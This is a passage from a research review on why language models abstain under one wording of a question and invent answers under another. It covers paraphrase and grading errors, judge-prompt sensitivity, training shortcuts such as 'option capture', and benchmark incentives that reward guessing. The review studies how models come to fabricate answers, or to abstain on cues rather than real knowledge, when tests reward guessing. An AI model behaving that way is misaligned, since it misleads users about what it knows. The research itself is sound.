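Numerical precision can change a model's results even when decoding is deterministic. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, running the same model at lower precision changed 10% to 12% of the outcome labels. This wouldn't create flips within a study that uses one precision throughout, but two laboratories using different precisions could disagree about which questions the same model abstains on.

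Deterministic decoding also hides how close each choice was. Suppose a model's first few words settle whether it abstains, and its chance of abstaining is 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Deterministic decoding would show a complete flip, although someone using the model at an ordinary temperature would hardly notice a difference. If the chance instead fell from 95% to 55%, deterministic decoding would show no change, but a user would get an answer nine times as often (45% instead of 5%) from a model that should usually have abstained.

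Noise can't explain a consistent shift in the average, because it affects original questions and paraphrases alike. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA rose by about 8 points when the questions were paraphrased. Random changes would largely cancel out over more than a thousand questions, so something about the paraphrases must have caused the rise, although it could have been a change in meaning.

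### Paraphrases that change the question

A small error rate in paraphrasing can affect many paraphrase sets. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, and these errors are independent, the share of eight-paraphrase sets that contain at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

Bad paraphrases probably cluster in questions that are hard to reword, so fewer sets would contain one than if they were spread evenly. But a single bad paraphrase can be enough to make a set count as mixed.

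On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues' human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on about 97% of a sample. If the other 3% were all faulty, about 22% of sets of eight would contain at least one faulty paraphrase, but only about 6% of randomly drawn pairs would. The pairwise measure is therefore much less sensitive to faulty paraphrases.

Faulty paraphrases could therefore account for at most about 6 of the 14 to 22 points of pairwise disagreement on SimpleQA. Noise could account for up to 7 more, which leaves as little as 1 point for the effect of wording on GPT-4.1 and 9 for Qwen-3 1.7B. The effect is probably larger, because a faulty paraphrase often wouldn't change the outcome. If the keeper's name wasn't in a model's training data, the model usually can't answer the original question or a slightly different one. But the GPT-4.1 results are weaker evidence of a wording effect than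 the Qwen-3 1.7B results.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter check on GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems. They kept a paraphrase only if both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 classified it as preserving the meaning. The table compares the mismatch rates under the two checks.

| Model | Mismatch, original check | Mismatch, stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
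| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

They conclude that faulty paraphrases don't explain their findings. That is convincing for the small models, whose mismatch rates hardly changed under the stricter check. But for the three OpenAI models in the table, mismatch fell by between a quarter and a half. Chance may have contributed, since each of these models' rates is based on about 30 questions or fewer. Still, the pattern makes sense, because when a model rarely fails on valid paraphrases, faulty ones make up more of its apparent failures. They report the stricter check only for GSM8K, so its effect on abstention is unknown.

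Using a model to check paraphrases can also hide instability. The checker may misread a valid but confusingly worded paraphrase and reject it, and such wordings are probably the most likely to confuse other models. Faghih and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because their filter is strict. But the figures are lower bounds only if the filter hides more instability than the faulty paraphrases add.

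People also write faulty paraphrases. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the rate of apparently abandoned answers ranged from 0.9% to between 25% and 30% across supposedly equivalent messages, because some left out the request to reconsider. The researchers had fixed the messages before collecting data and did not rewrite them afterwards, because that would have tuned the test to the results. Instead, they regraded the apparent abandonments to separate withdrawn answers from objections to the message.

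Using only one wording doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier study, the same researchers used a single sentence for each type of pushback. The odds that the 1-billion-parameter Llama model would give up its answer appeared to be four times as high after emotional pushback as after plain disagreement. With five versions of each type, the difference disappeared, so it had come from the particular sentences rather than from emotional pressure.

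Repeated sampling doesn't fix a faulty paraphrase either. The variance split in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is valid only if every wording measures the same thing, which requires keeping the task, answer format and scoring the same. Suppose the two wordings under which model A always abstained had left out the word "first". Orran Point had many keepers, so the model would have had good reason not to name one. The variance of 0.20 between wordings would then partly reflect a sensible response to a different question.

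Comparing models can expose some faults in a test. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of theirs partly because one instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. "No" meant opposite things under the two wordings, so a model that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. They noticed that the apparent rate of inconsistency was nearly the same for every model, which suggested a problem with the test. Likewise, if almost every model changes its outcome under one paraphrase, researchers should reread that paraphrase. It may still be valid, since models trained on similar text can share a weakness.

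### Rigid grading

A grader can also create a flip by marking two equivalent replies differently. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six datasets with 12 prompt templates each. They compared common automatic scoring methods with a judge model. One automatic method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

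On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the automatic method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. By this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge graded the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Automatic scoring was more reliable on mathematics problems, where a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

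This is strong evidence that average accuracy depends less on the template than earlier studies suggested, but weaker evidence about individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates. The answers to a question were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 52% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test, and 73% overall. So although Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, it got about one question in seven right under some templates and wrong under others. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases, and it appeared here even though people graded the answers.

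On SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1-mini supplied the sampled answers, correctness changed on six of the 50 questions (12%). Faghih and colleagues found mixed outcomes for the same model on 18% of their SimpleQA paraphrase sets. The two rates are reasonably close, given that the first comes from only 50 questions and that Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself and counted abstention as a separate outcome.

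Hua and colleagues' results are weak evidence about abstention. Their SimpleQA templates left the question unchanged and mostly added a line before it, such as an invitation to "channel your inner detective". The study also measured only accuracy, so "I don't know" and an invented name both counted as failures. A model could switch between the two from one template to the next without affecting the results.

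Rigid grading can do more harm when a study measures abstention. If a reply has no clear option letter, a common fallback is to take the first A, B or C anywhere in it, so "Cannot be determined" counts as option C. Rath found that this rule would have corrupted up to 91% of the extracted answers for the worst-affected models, and used a stricter procedure instead.

A study's conclusion can also depend on whether it groups abstentions with wrong answers. In the capitulation study, plain disagreement made Qwen2.5-1.5B switch to a wrong answer more often than emotional pushback did. When the researchers also counted replies that withdrew the answer without giving another, emotional pushback appeared more disruptive, although that difference could have been due to chance.

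### Judges that depend on their own instructions

Using a model as the judge avoids rigid matching but introduces other errors. In the capitulation study, the judge's labels matched one author's on 81% of 200 replies. The author agreed with 26 of the 29 replies the judge labelled as withdrawn answers. The "unclear" label was much less reliable, as the author found a plainly correct answer in seven of the 12 replies that received it.

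Random grading errors, like faulty paraphrases, add up across a set. If a judge mislabels 2% of replies at random, about 15% of sets of eight will contain a wrong label. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring their judges to agree. But the replies that judges disagree about are likely to include some that mix doubt and assertion, such as "I'm not sure, probably Mackay". Leaving them out could make a model look more consistent than it is.

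Judges can also change their verdicts when someone rewords their own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by giving each judge the same material under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They then repeated the identical prompts and calculated

$$\text{effect of rewording} = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats}$$

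| Task | Possible verdicts | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the researchers were confident that the effect exceeded 2 points only for accuracy and coherence. Much of the coherence effect came from the five-point scale, and it shrank to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high or low. Broad labels such as correct, wrong and abstained should therefore be safer than fine-grained scores. However, no one had independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent.

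Subtracting the noise can be misleading when there is a lot of it. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 67% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62% of the time. When the same wording was repeated, Llama always gave the same rating, but DeepSeek did so only 67% of the time. The estimated effect of rewording was therefore 33 percentage points for Llama and 5 for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's ratings were less dependable. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions when agreement on repeats is below 90%. Likewise, a small wording effect on abstention isn't evidence of consistency when the noise is high.

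Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects with five judges and five versions of each instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when judges were given identical prompts repeatedly at almost zero temperature. When judges scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5 under different versions of an instruction, kappa averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B.

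Some of the instructions weren't exact paraphrases. In one, the criterion was whether a response was "understandable", and in another it was whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. But people who worked from the reworded instructions still reached an average kappa of 0.80 across tasks, so differences in meaning probably don't explain most of the judges' disagreement.

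Because a judge is sensitive to its instructions, two studies that instruct it differently could report different abstention rates for identical replies. Within a study, this sensitivity doesn't create flips between paraphrases if the instructions stay the same. But flips could still arise if the judge reads the reworded question along with each reply, because its prompt then changes with every paraphrase. Researchers can prevent this by always showing the judge the original question.

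## Why might training tie honest behaviour to surface cues?

Training can tie abstention to surface cues because models learn when to say "I don't know" from examples that are written without testing what the model knows. Experiments on small models have found this with one cue, an abstention option in a multiple-choice question. In larger models, some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to such cues looks more like ordinary uncertainty. No one appears to have traced the whole process from the wording of training examples to changes in a model's behaviour between paraphrases.

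### The shortcut argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The examples of abstention in a model's training data take only a few forms, such as the same kinds of question and the same stock phrases.
2. Training rewards the model for producing those forms.
3. A feature of the prompt that predicts when they appear is easier to learn than the limits of the model's own knowledge.
4. Nothing in training penalises a model for relying on that feature.

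The second step follows from how instruction tuning works. For a request *x* and an example response made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss falls when the model assigns more probability to each word of the example response. If that response is "I don't know", making those words more likely after the request lowers the loss whether or not the model has the answer stored. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether it does.

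A model could learn to say "I don't know" based on how a question is worded rather than whether it knows the answer. Suppose a training dataset contains 100 questions about lighthouse keepers, and the model can answer only 50 of them. The 50 it can't answer all begin "Do you know who", and the example response is "I don't know". The other 50 begin "Name the", and the example response is a name. The model could fit this data equally well by checking whether it recalls a name or by reading only the first few words, so the data gives no reason to prefer the honest rule. If the model learned to rely on the opening words, it would invent a name when given a new question it can't answer, such as "Name the first person to keep the light at Orran Point", instead of saying it doesn't know.

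Real training data is far more varied, so no single phrase would work this well, but an imperfect cue can still lower the loss.

### What abstention examples teach

A small number of training examples can strongly affect how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced abstention to individual examples in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. If *f* measures how readily the model gives abstaining replies to 300 target questions, the influence of an example *z* is

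$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Training on *z* moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on *z*, $-\nabla\mathcal{L}$. The formula compares this with the direction that makes abstention more likely, $\nabla f$, and *H* corrects for the curvature of the overall loss. A positive score means that giving *z* more weight should increase abstention.

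In one high-scoring example, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines to give one. In a low-scoring example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway.

Luo and colleagues then retrained the models with changes to 2.5% of the data. When they replaced the responses in the most influential examples with abstentions, the models abstained on more unanswerable questions, and when they replaced those responses with answers, the models abstained on fewer. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had smaller effects, and deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect.

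This is good evidence for the second step, because only the responses changed, not the requests. Abstention also increased most for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues had targeted. The models had therefore learned something about kinds of question, which is a more sensible basis for abstaining than a stock phrase. The experiment doesn't test the first step, because the replacement responses used many different phrases and weren't compared with a narrower set.

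Comparisons between training stages also suggest that models learn to abstain on the kinds of question they see in training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model went through instruction tuning, then preference training, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. Both stages increased abstention on most kinds of question that called for it, but instruction tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions that left out a necessary detail, like the one about the dog's medicine. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions, though they didn't test this by adding some.

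The final training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check, reduced abstention. Results were consistent for the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3.

Preference training can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In four families of open models, Moon compared the probabilities models assigned to their chosen multiple-choice options with their accuracy. Preference training widened the gap by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so simply rescaling them removed most of the harm to calibration. None of these comparisons between training stages reworded the questions, so they don't show which stage causes flips.

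### Option capture

Rath provides the clearest evidence that a model can learn a shortcut instead of its own limits. He trained SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 general requests. In some versions of the training data, he mixed in unanswerable multiple-choice questions about people, like those in his noise-floor test, and used the letter of the "unknown" option as the example response.

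Rath then gave the models 2,376 school science questions, with and without an extra option, "Cannot be determined". This option was never right.

| Training | Accuracy without the option | Chose the option when offered | Accuracy with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | 14% | 73% |
| General requests only | 76% | 3% | 76% |
| With 1% abstention examples | 77% | 63% | 34% |
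| With 5% abstention examples | 76% | 85% | 15% |
| With 7% abstention examples | 75% | 95% | 4% |
| With 5% matched pairs | 75% | 36% | 55% |

The models trained on abstention examples had learned to choose an abstention option whenever one was available, which Rath calls option capture. They hadn't lost their scientific knowledge or become cautious in general.

The matched pairs test the fourth step. They penalise the shortcut directly, because the example response to the answerable question in each pair is the right answer rather than "unknown". Yet the model still declined to name a person in almost all the answerable questions about people, and it chose the abstention option on 36% of the science questions. The shortcut can therefore persist despite some penalty, at least in a model this small.

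It can also take very few examples. When matched pairs made up 0.5% of the data, or roughly 260 examples, the model chose the option on 39% of a harder set of science questions, compared with 7% for the original model. Preference training that favoured the "unknown" letter raised the figure to 87%.

Varying the format of the examples prevented capture. When matched pairs in several formats made up 5% of the data, the model chose the option on only 5% of the harder science questions. This supports the first step, since the shortcut didn't appear when the examples varied in format. But the trained model still didn't abstain well, because it didn't preserve the original model's pattern of abstentions.

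Abstention examples aren't the only possible cause of capture. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, chose the option several times as often after training on the general requests alone. Rath tested no larger model and used a very visible cue, so the results don't show that a larger model would learn to abstain after one ordinary phrasing and answer after another.

### A trained threshold that one sentence switches off

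Moon found a similar weakness with short-answer questions, even though his training examples did account for what the model knew. He first estimated how likely the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was to answer each of 2,276 trivia questions correctly. He then trained the model on prompts that included a scoring rule. When the rule set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the example response gave an answer only if the estimate exceeded that threshold.

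After this training, the model answered 1% of test questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered at least 93%. Asking for a short reply doesn't make the model more likely to be right or a mistake less serious, so its caution depended on the form of the prompt.

The model didn't learn a general rule about thresholds either. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed this, but the request for brevity still raised the share of questions answered to 93%.

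Moon also tested how the model chose which questions to answer. The model chose better than a policy based on the questions' surface features, so it had learned more than a crude shortcut. But it chose no better than a policy based on how often other models got the questions right. It had apparently learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it would get wrong itself.

A model's sense of which questions are hard serves users much better than a stock phrase, and it should carry over to paraphrases fairly well. It fails when the model lacks an easy fact or happens to know an obscure one. Qwen2.5-7B did better when trained on estimates of its own accuracy than on estimates of another model's. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model can learn something about its own knowledge.

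### Does an "Unknown" option create false uncertainty?

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that larger models also abstain because of the form of a prompt. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some facts. Every problem had a definite answer. Adding an "Unknown" option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to just under 60%. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time.

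The results may not apply to the public versions of these models. A partner company ran the models on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that having an extra option matters more than its wording, and that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstention.

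The random words are weaker evidence than they seem. The instruction still listed the possible verdicts on the conclusion as true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" in one of the two datasets). With three verdicts and three labels, "Cerulean" could only stand for the third. One model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it had worked out the label's meaning from the rest of the prompt and was not responding only to surface form.

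Adding the "undetermined" option also changed the problem. If a conclusion must be either true or false, a model that can't find a proof has some reason to guess "false". With the new option, it has a reason to choose "undetermined" instead.

In one published example, the facts imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, so the claim that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano missed part of this argument. It reasoned that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as a case where the model reached the right answer, "false", and then abstained. But the model had shown only that the claim doesn't follow from the facts, not that it is false, so "Uncertain" was a fair report of what it had worked out.

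### How many of the abstentions were real uncertainty?

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues returned to the problems on which they had abstained. They told each model to pay more attention and to choose true or false. The models were right 66% of the time on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \qquad k = 0.32$$

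On this reading, about a third of the abstentions were on problems the models could solve, and the rest reflected real uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that were artifacts. The true share could be lower, because a model can do better than a coin toss without knowing the answer. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would also be right 66% of the time, and it would have good reason to abstain whenever a wrong answer was much worse than none. The models were also making a second attempt, with a strong hint that the problem had a solution.

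The original results give another estimate that doesn't depend on the second attempt. Suppose the new option changed nothing except that the models chose it on some problems. The lost accuracy then consists of problems they had previously got right and now abstained on. Dividing the accuracy lost by the abstention rate gives their earlier accuracy on those problems:

$$\frac{19.8}{34.5} \approx 57\%$$

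This is only slightly better than guessing and corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers. The same calculation for Rath's models shows what a real artifact looks like.

| Model and test | Chose the option | Accuracy lost | Earlier accuracy on those questions | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three larger models, true/false logic | 34.5% | 19.8 points | 57% | 50% |
| Original SmolLM2-360M, harder science | 93.4% | 23 points | 25% | 25% |
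| SmolLM2-1.7B after 5% matched pairs, science | 36.4% | 20 points | 55% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B after 7% abstention examples, science | 95.4% | 71 points | 74% | 25% |

The SmolLM2-1.7B models abstained on many questions they could answer. The original 360-million-parameter model abstained on almost everything, but it had only been guessing. Rath treats its behaviour as the kind of artifact Ling and colleagues describe, though it looks more like appropriate caution. The three larger models are much closer to this case than to option capture.

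On the harder logic dataset, GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% right without the "Unknown" option, then chose that option on 69.4% of the problems when it was available. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case against real uncertainty. But a model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 62% without the option. With the option, GPT-5.4-nano got 23.2% right, which nearly matches that 24%. When it had to answer the problems it had abstained on, it scored 52.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

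Some of the abstentions were probably still mistakes. In the most favourable combination of model and dataset, accuracy on the second attempt was 83%, which would mean the model knew about two thirds of the answers. The models also gave unanswerability as the reason for at least 94.6% of their abstentions, although every problem had an answer. They often seem to have misclassified problems they couldn't solve as unanswerable.

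The multiple-choice results may be the best evidence that form matters. Adding an "Unknown" option to four sets of ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. GPT-5.4-nano got just 51% of one set right, so it must have been unsure about many of the questions, yet it chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of them. The same model abstained readily on logic problems, where the instruction named "undetermined" as a possible verdict. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model may keep guessing when "Unknown" is merely available and abstain when the instructions present it as a normal answer.

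### What the layers and model sizes show

Ling and colleagues also looked for the layer at which abstention appears in a model. They used a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They applied it to three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with and without "UNKNOWN" among the permitted answers.

The probability of "UNKNOWN" rose mainly in the last eight of the 33 layers. In those layers, adding the option raised its log-probability relative to the other answers by an average of 13.9 in the instruction-tuned version and 4.7 in the base version, which was trained only to predict text. The increase was 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Ling and colleagues conclude that later layers override an answer preserved in the middle layers, mainly because of instruction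 tuning.

The difference between versions is large, but instruction-following could explain it more simply than false uncertainty. An instruction-tuned model is good at keeping to the permitted answers, so it should give "UNKNOWN" almost no probability when the prompt doesn't allow that answer and much more when it does.

The claim that the middle layers preserve the correct answer is also an inference, because the researchers didn't measure "true" or "false" there. They did use a separate program to judge which answer the models' written reasoning supported. When a model abstained, its reasoning supported the right answer 40.6% of the time and the opposite answer 37.4% of the time. These rates are too close to show that the models had usually found the right answer and then suppressed it.

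The comparison across model sizes is better evidence that instruction tuning plays some part. Ling and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, even though they were more accurate. On the harder logic dataset, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention on problems that had an answer. The difference in abstention was much smaller in the two larger sizes.

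As model size increased, abstention fell in the instruction-tuned versions and rose in the base versions until the difference between them disappeared. So instruction tuning can't be the only source of the behaviour. A large base model may learn from ordinary text that people choose "unknown" when it's an option and the answer isn't obvious.

### The incentive to guess

The shortcut argument explains how a model could learn to abstain in the wrong places. To explain why it would guess at all, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

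Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. The first figure is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the paper prints 2. Suppose a model is 30% sure that Mackay was the first keeper at Orran Point. Under ordinary grading, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average. Under this rule, it costs

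$$0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

so the model should abstain. Researchers can also work backwards from a penalty to a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering pays only when a system is at least 80% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin before instruction tuning. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. However, OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

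The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but experiments have to establish how much fabrication it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without separating them experimentally. The Tülu 3 results give the incentive explanation some indirect support. Abstention fell after training that rewarded checkable correct answers, but that training also changed other things about the model.

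### Why incentives alone don't explain dependence on wording

Ordinary grading doesn't penalize errors, so the best policy is to guess under every wording, which would make a model consistently dishonest. With a penalty for errors, the best policy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds a threshold. If a paraphrase doesn't change the model's chance of being right, its decision should stay the same. These incentives can lead a model to admit ignorance under one wording and invent a name under another only if the wording changes what the model recalls, or if the model has learned to behave differently under different wordings.

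The theory about base models does not account for paraphrases either. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has its own randomly chosen answer, independent of the answers to all other prompts, so two wordings of the lighthouse question would count as unrelated questions.

But the same theory suggests a source of surface cues. In the theory, "I don't know" can appear in the training text at a different rate after each prompt, and a base model that fits the text well will reproduce those rates. They reflect what the writers knew, not what the model knows. If people often reply "no idea" to "any idea who first kept the Orran Point light?" but rarely to an exam question about the same keeper, a base model will tend to do the same.

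Later training could strengthen such a difference. If developers reward correct answers on exam-style questions and honest caution in ordinary conversation, a model could learn to guess when a question looks like it comes from an exam and to admit ignorance when it looks like part of a chat. This would fit the SimpleQA results of Faghih and colleagues, in which most models abstained less on the original test questions than on paraphrases. No published experiment appears to have tested this explanation, and simpler explanations are also possible, such as the paraphrases being slightly vaguer than the originals.

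Stating the incentive in the prompt helps some models, but not reliably. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' work, includes a case study of four frontier models. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

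Moon's smaller models had trouble following the threshold even when he told them the probability that their answer was right and they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when he removed the question and left only the numbers, so they were somewhat better at applying the rule in the abstract than to their own answers.

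As with the added reply instruction, wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions under the original rule, 35% under one paraphrase and 10% under another. When the prompt permitted abstention but stated no threshold, they abstained on 55%.

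## Does the model's internal sense of what it knows change with the wording?

In small models, the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones mostly survives ordinary changes in writing style. It weakens when typos, odd word order or translation distort the text. Researchers can also read signals about whether a model can answer a question from its internals, but no one appears to have checked whether these signals stay the same when the question is paraphrased.

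Suppose a model answers "I don't know" under one wording of the lighthouse question and makes up a keeper's name under another. Its internal state might indicate under both wordings that it has no name stored, in which case the problem is how the model turns that state into an answer. Or the internal state might also depend on the wording, and fail to mark the name as missing under the second one. Developers could train the model to act on the existing signal in the first case, but in the second there would be no reliable signal to act on.

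### What a probe measures

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to read off some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. With *h* for the activations, a linear probe learns a weight for each number (*w*) and a constant (*b*), and then estimates

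$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights define a direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations of false statements from those of true statements.

A probe is usually measured by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

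A probe can fail on reworded text for two different reasons. In this invented example, the model has only two activations:

| Wording | True statements | False statements | Probe trained on wording A | New probe trained on this wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | Works | Works |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | Fails | Works |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Fails | Fails |

Under wording B, the model's representation still separates true from false, but the difference has moved to the second number, which the old probe doesn't use. Under wording C, the representation no longer separates them. The old probe scores 0.5 in both cases, so researchers have to train a new one to tell the two failures apart. If the old probe does work on a new wording, the representation must still separate true from false there.

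The AUC, like the calibration scores, summarises many statements, so it can stay the same even when a rewording changes the score of a single fact.

### New probes for distorted text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested new probes on altered text, so their results concern the model's representation and not just how well a probe transfers to new wording. They took true and false statements from four datasets and added typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda ("The first keeper, Gearie was"). They tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

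On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell on these statements and on the other three datasets as the altered text became harder for the model to predict. Haller and colleagues use this difficulty as a sign that the text resembles the training text less. On MMLU, the AUC fell about as steeply for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form as for the full set.

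The decline, which Haller and colleagues describe as a collapse, varied greatly between models. It was steepest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the decline was not clearly different from zero on any of the four datasets. The larger Llama's representation may not be more fragile, since a probe for it has to learn from longer lists of activations with the same number of examples. When the researchers instead of a probe used the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked about a statement, larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

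The size of the decline is hard to judge. The paper reports it as a "standardized" slope of AUC against how hard the text is to predict, and this slope reaches −5.3 for the largest Llama on MMLU. If both quantities were standardised, a slope from a single predictor could not go below −1. The slopes are therefore better for ranking the models than for measuring how much AUC each one lost.

Negating the statements did not worsen the probes' performance, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Negating every statement swaps the true and false labels, so a model that ignored the word "not" would still separate the two groups, and a new probe would learn the reversed labels. When the researchers asked the model directly whether negated statements were correct, its judgments got worse.

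None of the alterations is a natural paraphrase. A typo in a name or a bad translation can also remove information that the model needs. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text, then always read the activations at the end of the statement. A rearranged sentence ends on a different word, so the model might still represent its truth at a layer or word they didn't test. The experiment is good evidence that distortion weakens the signal at the layer and position they tested, but weak evidence about the effect of changing "Who was the first keeper?" to "Name the first keeper".

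### The same facts in ordinary styles

A test on medical questions is much closer to ordinary rewording. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and casual internet English with words like "tbh". For four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style, then tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

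| Change from the training text | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|
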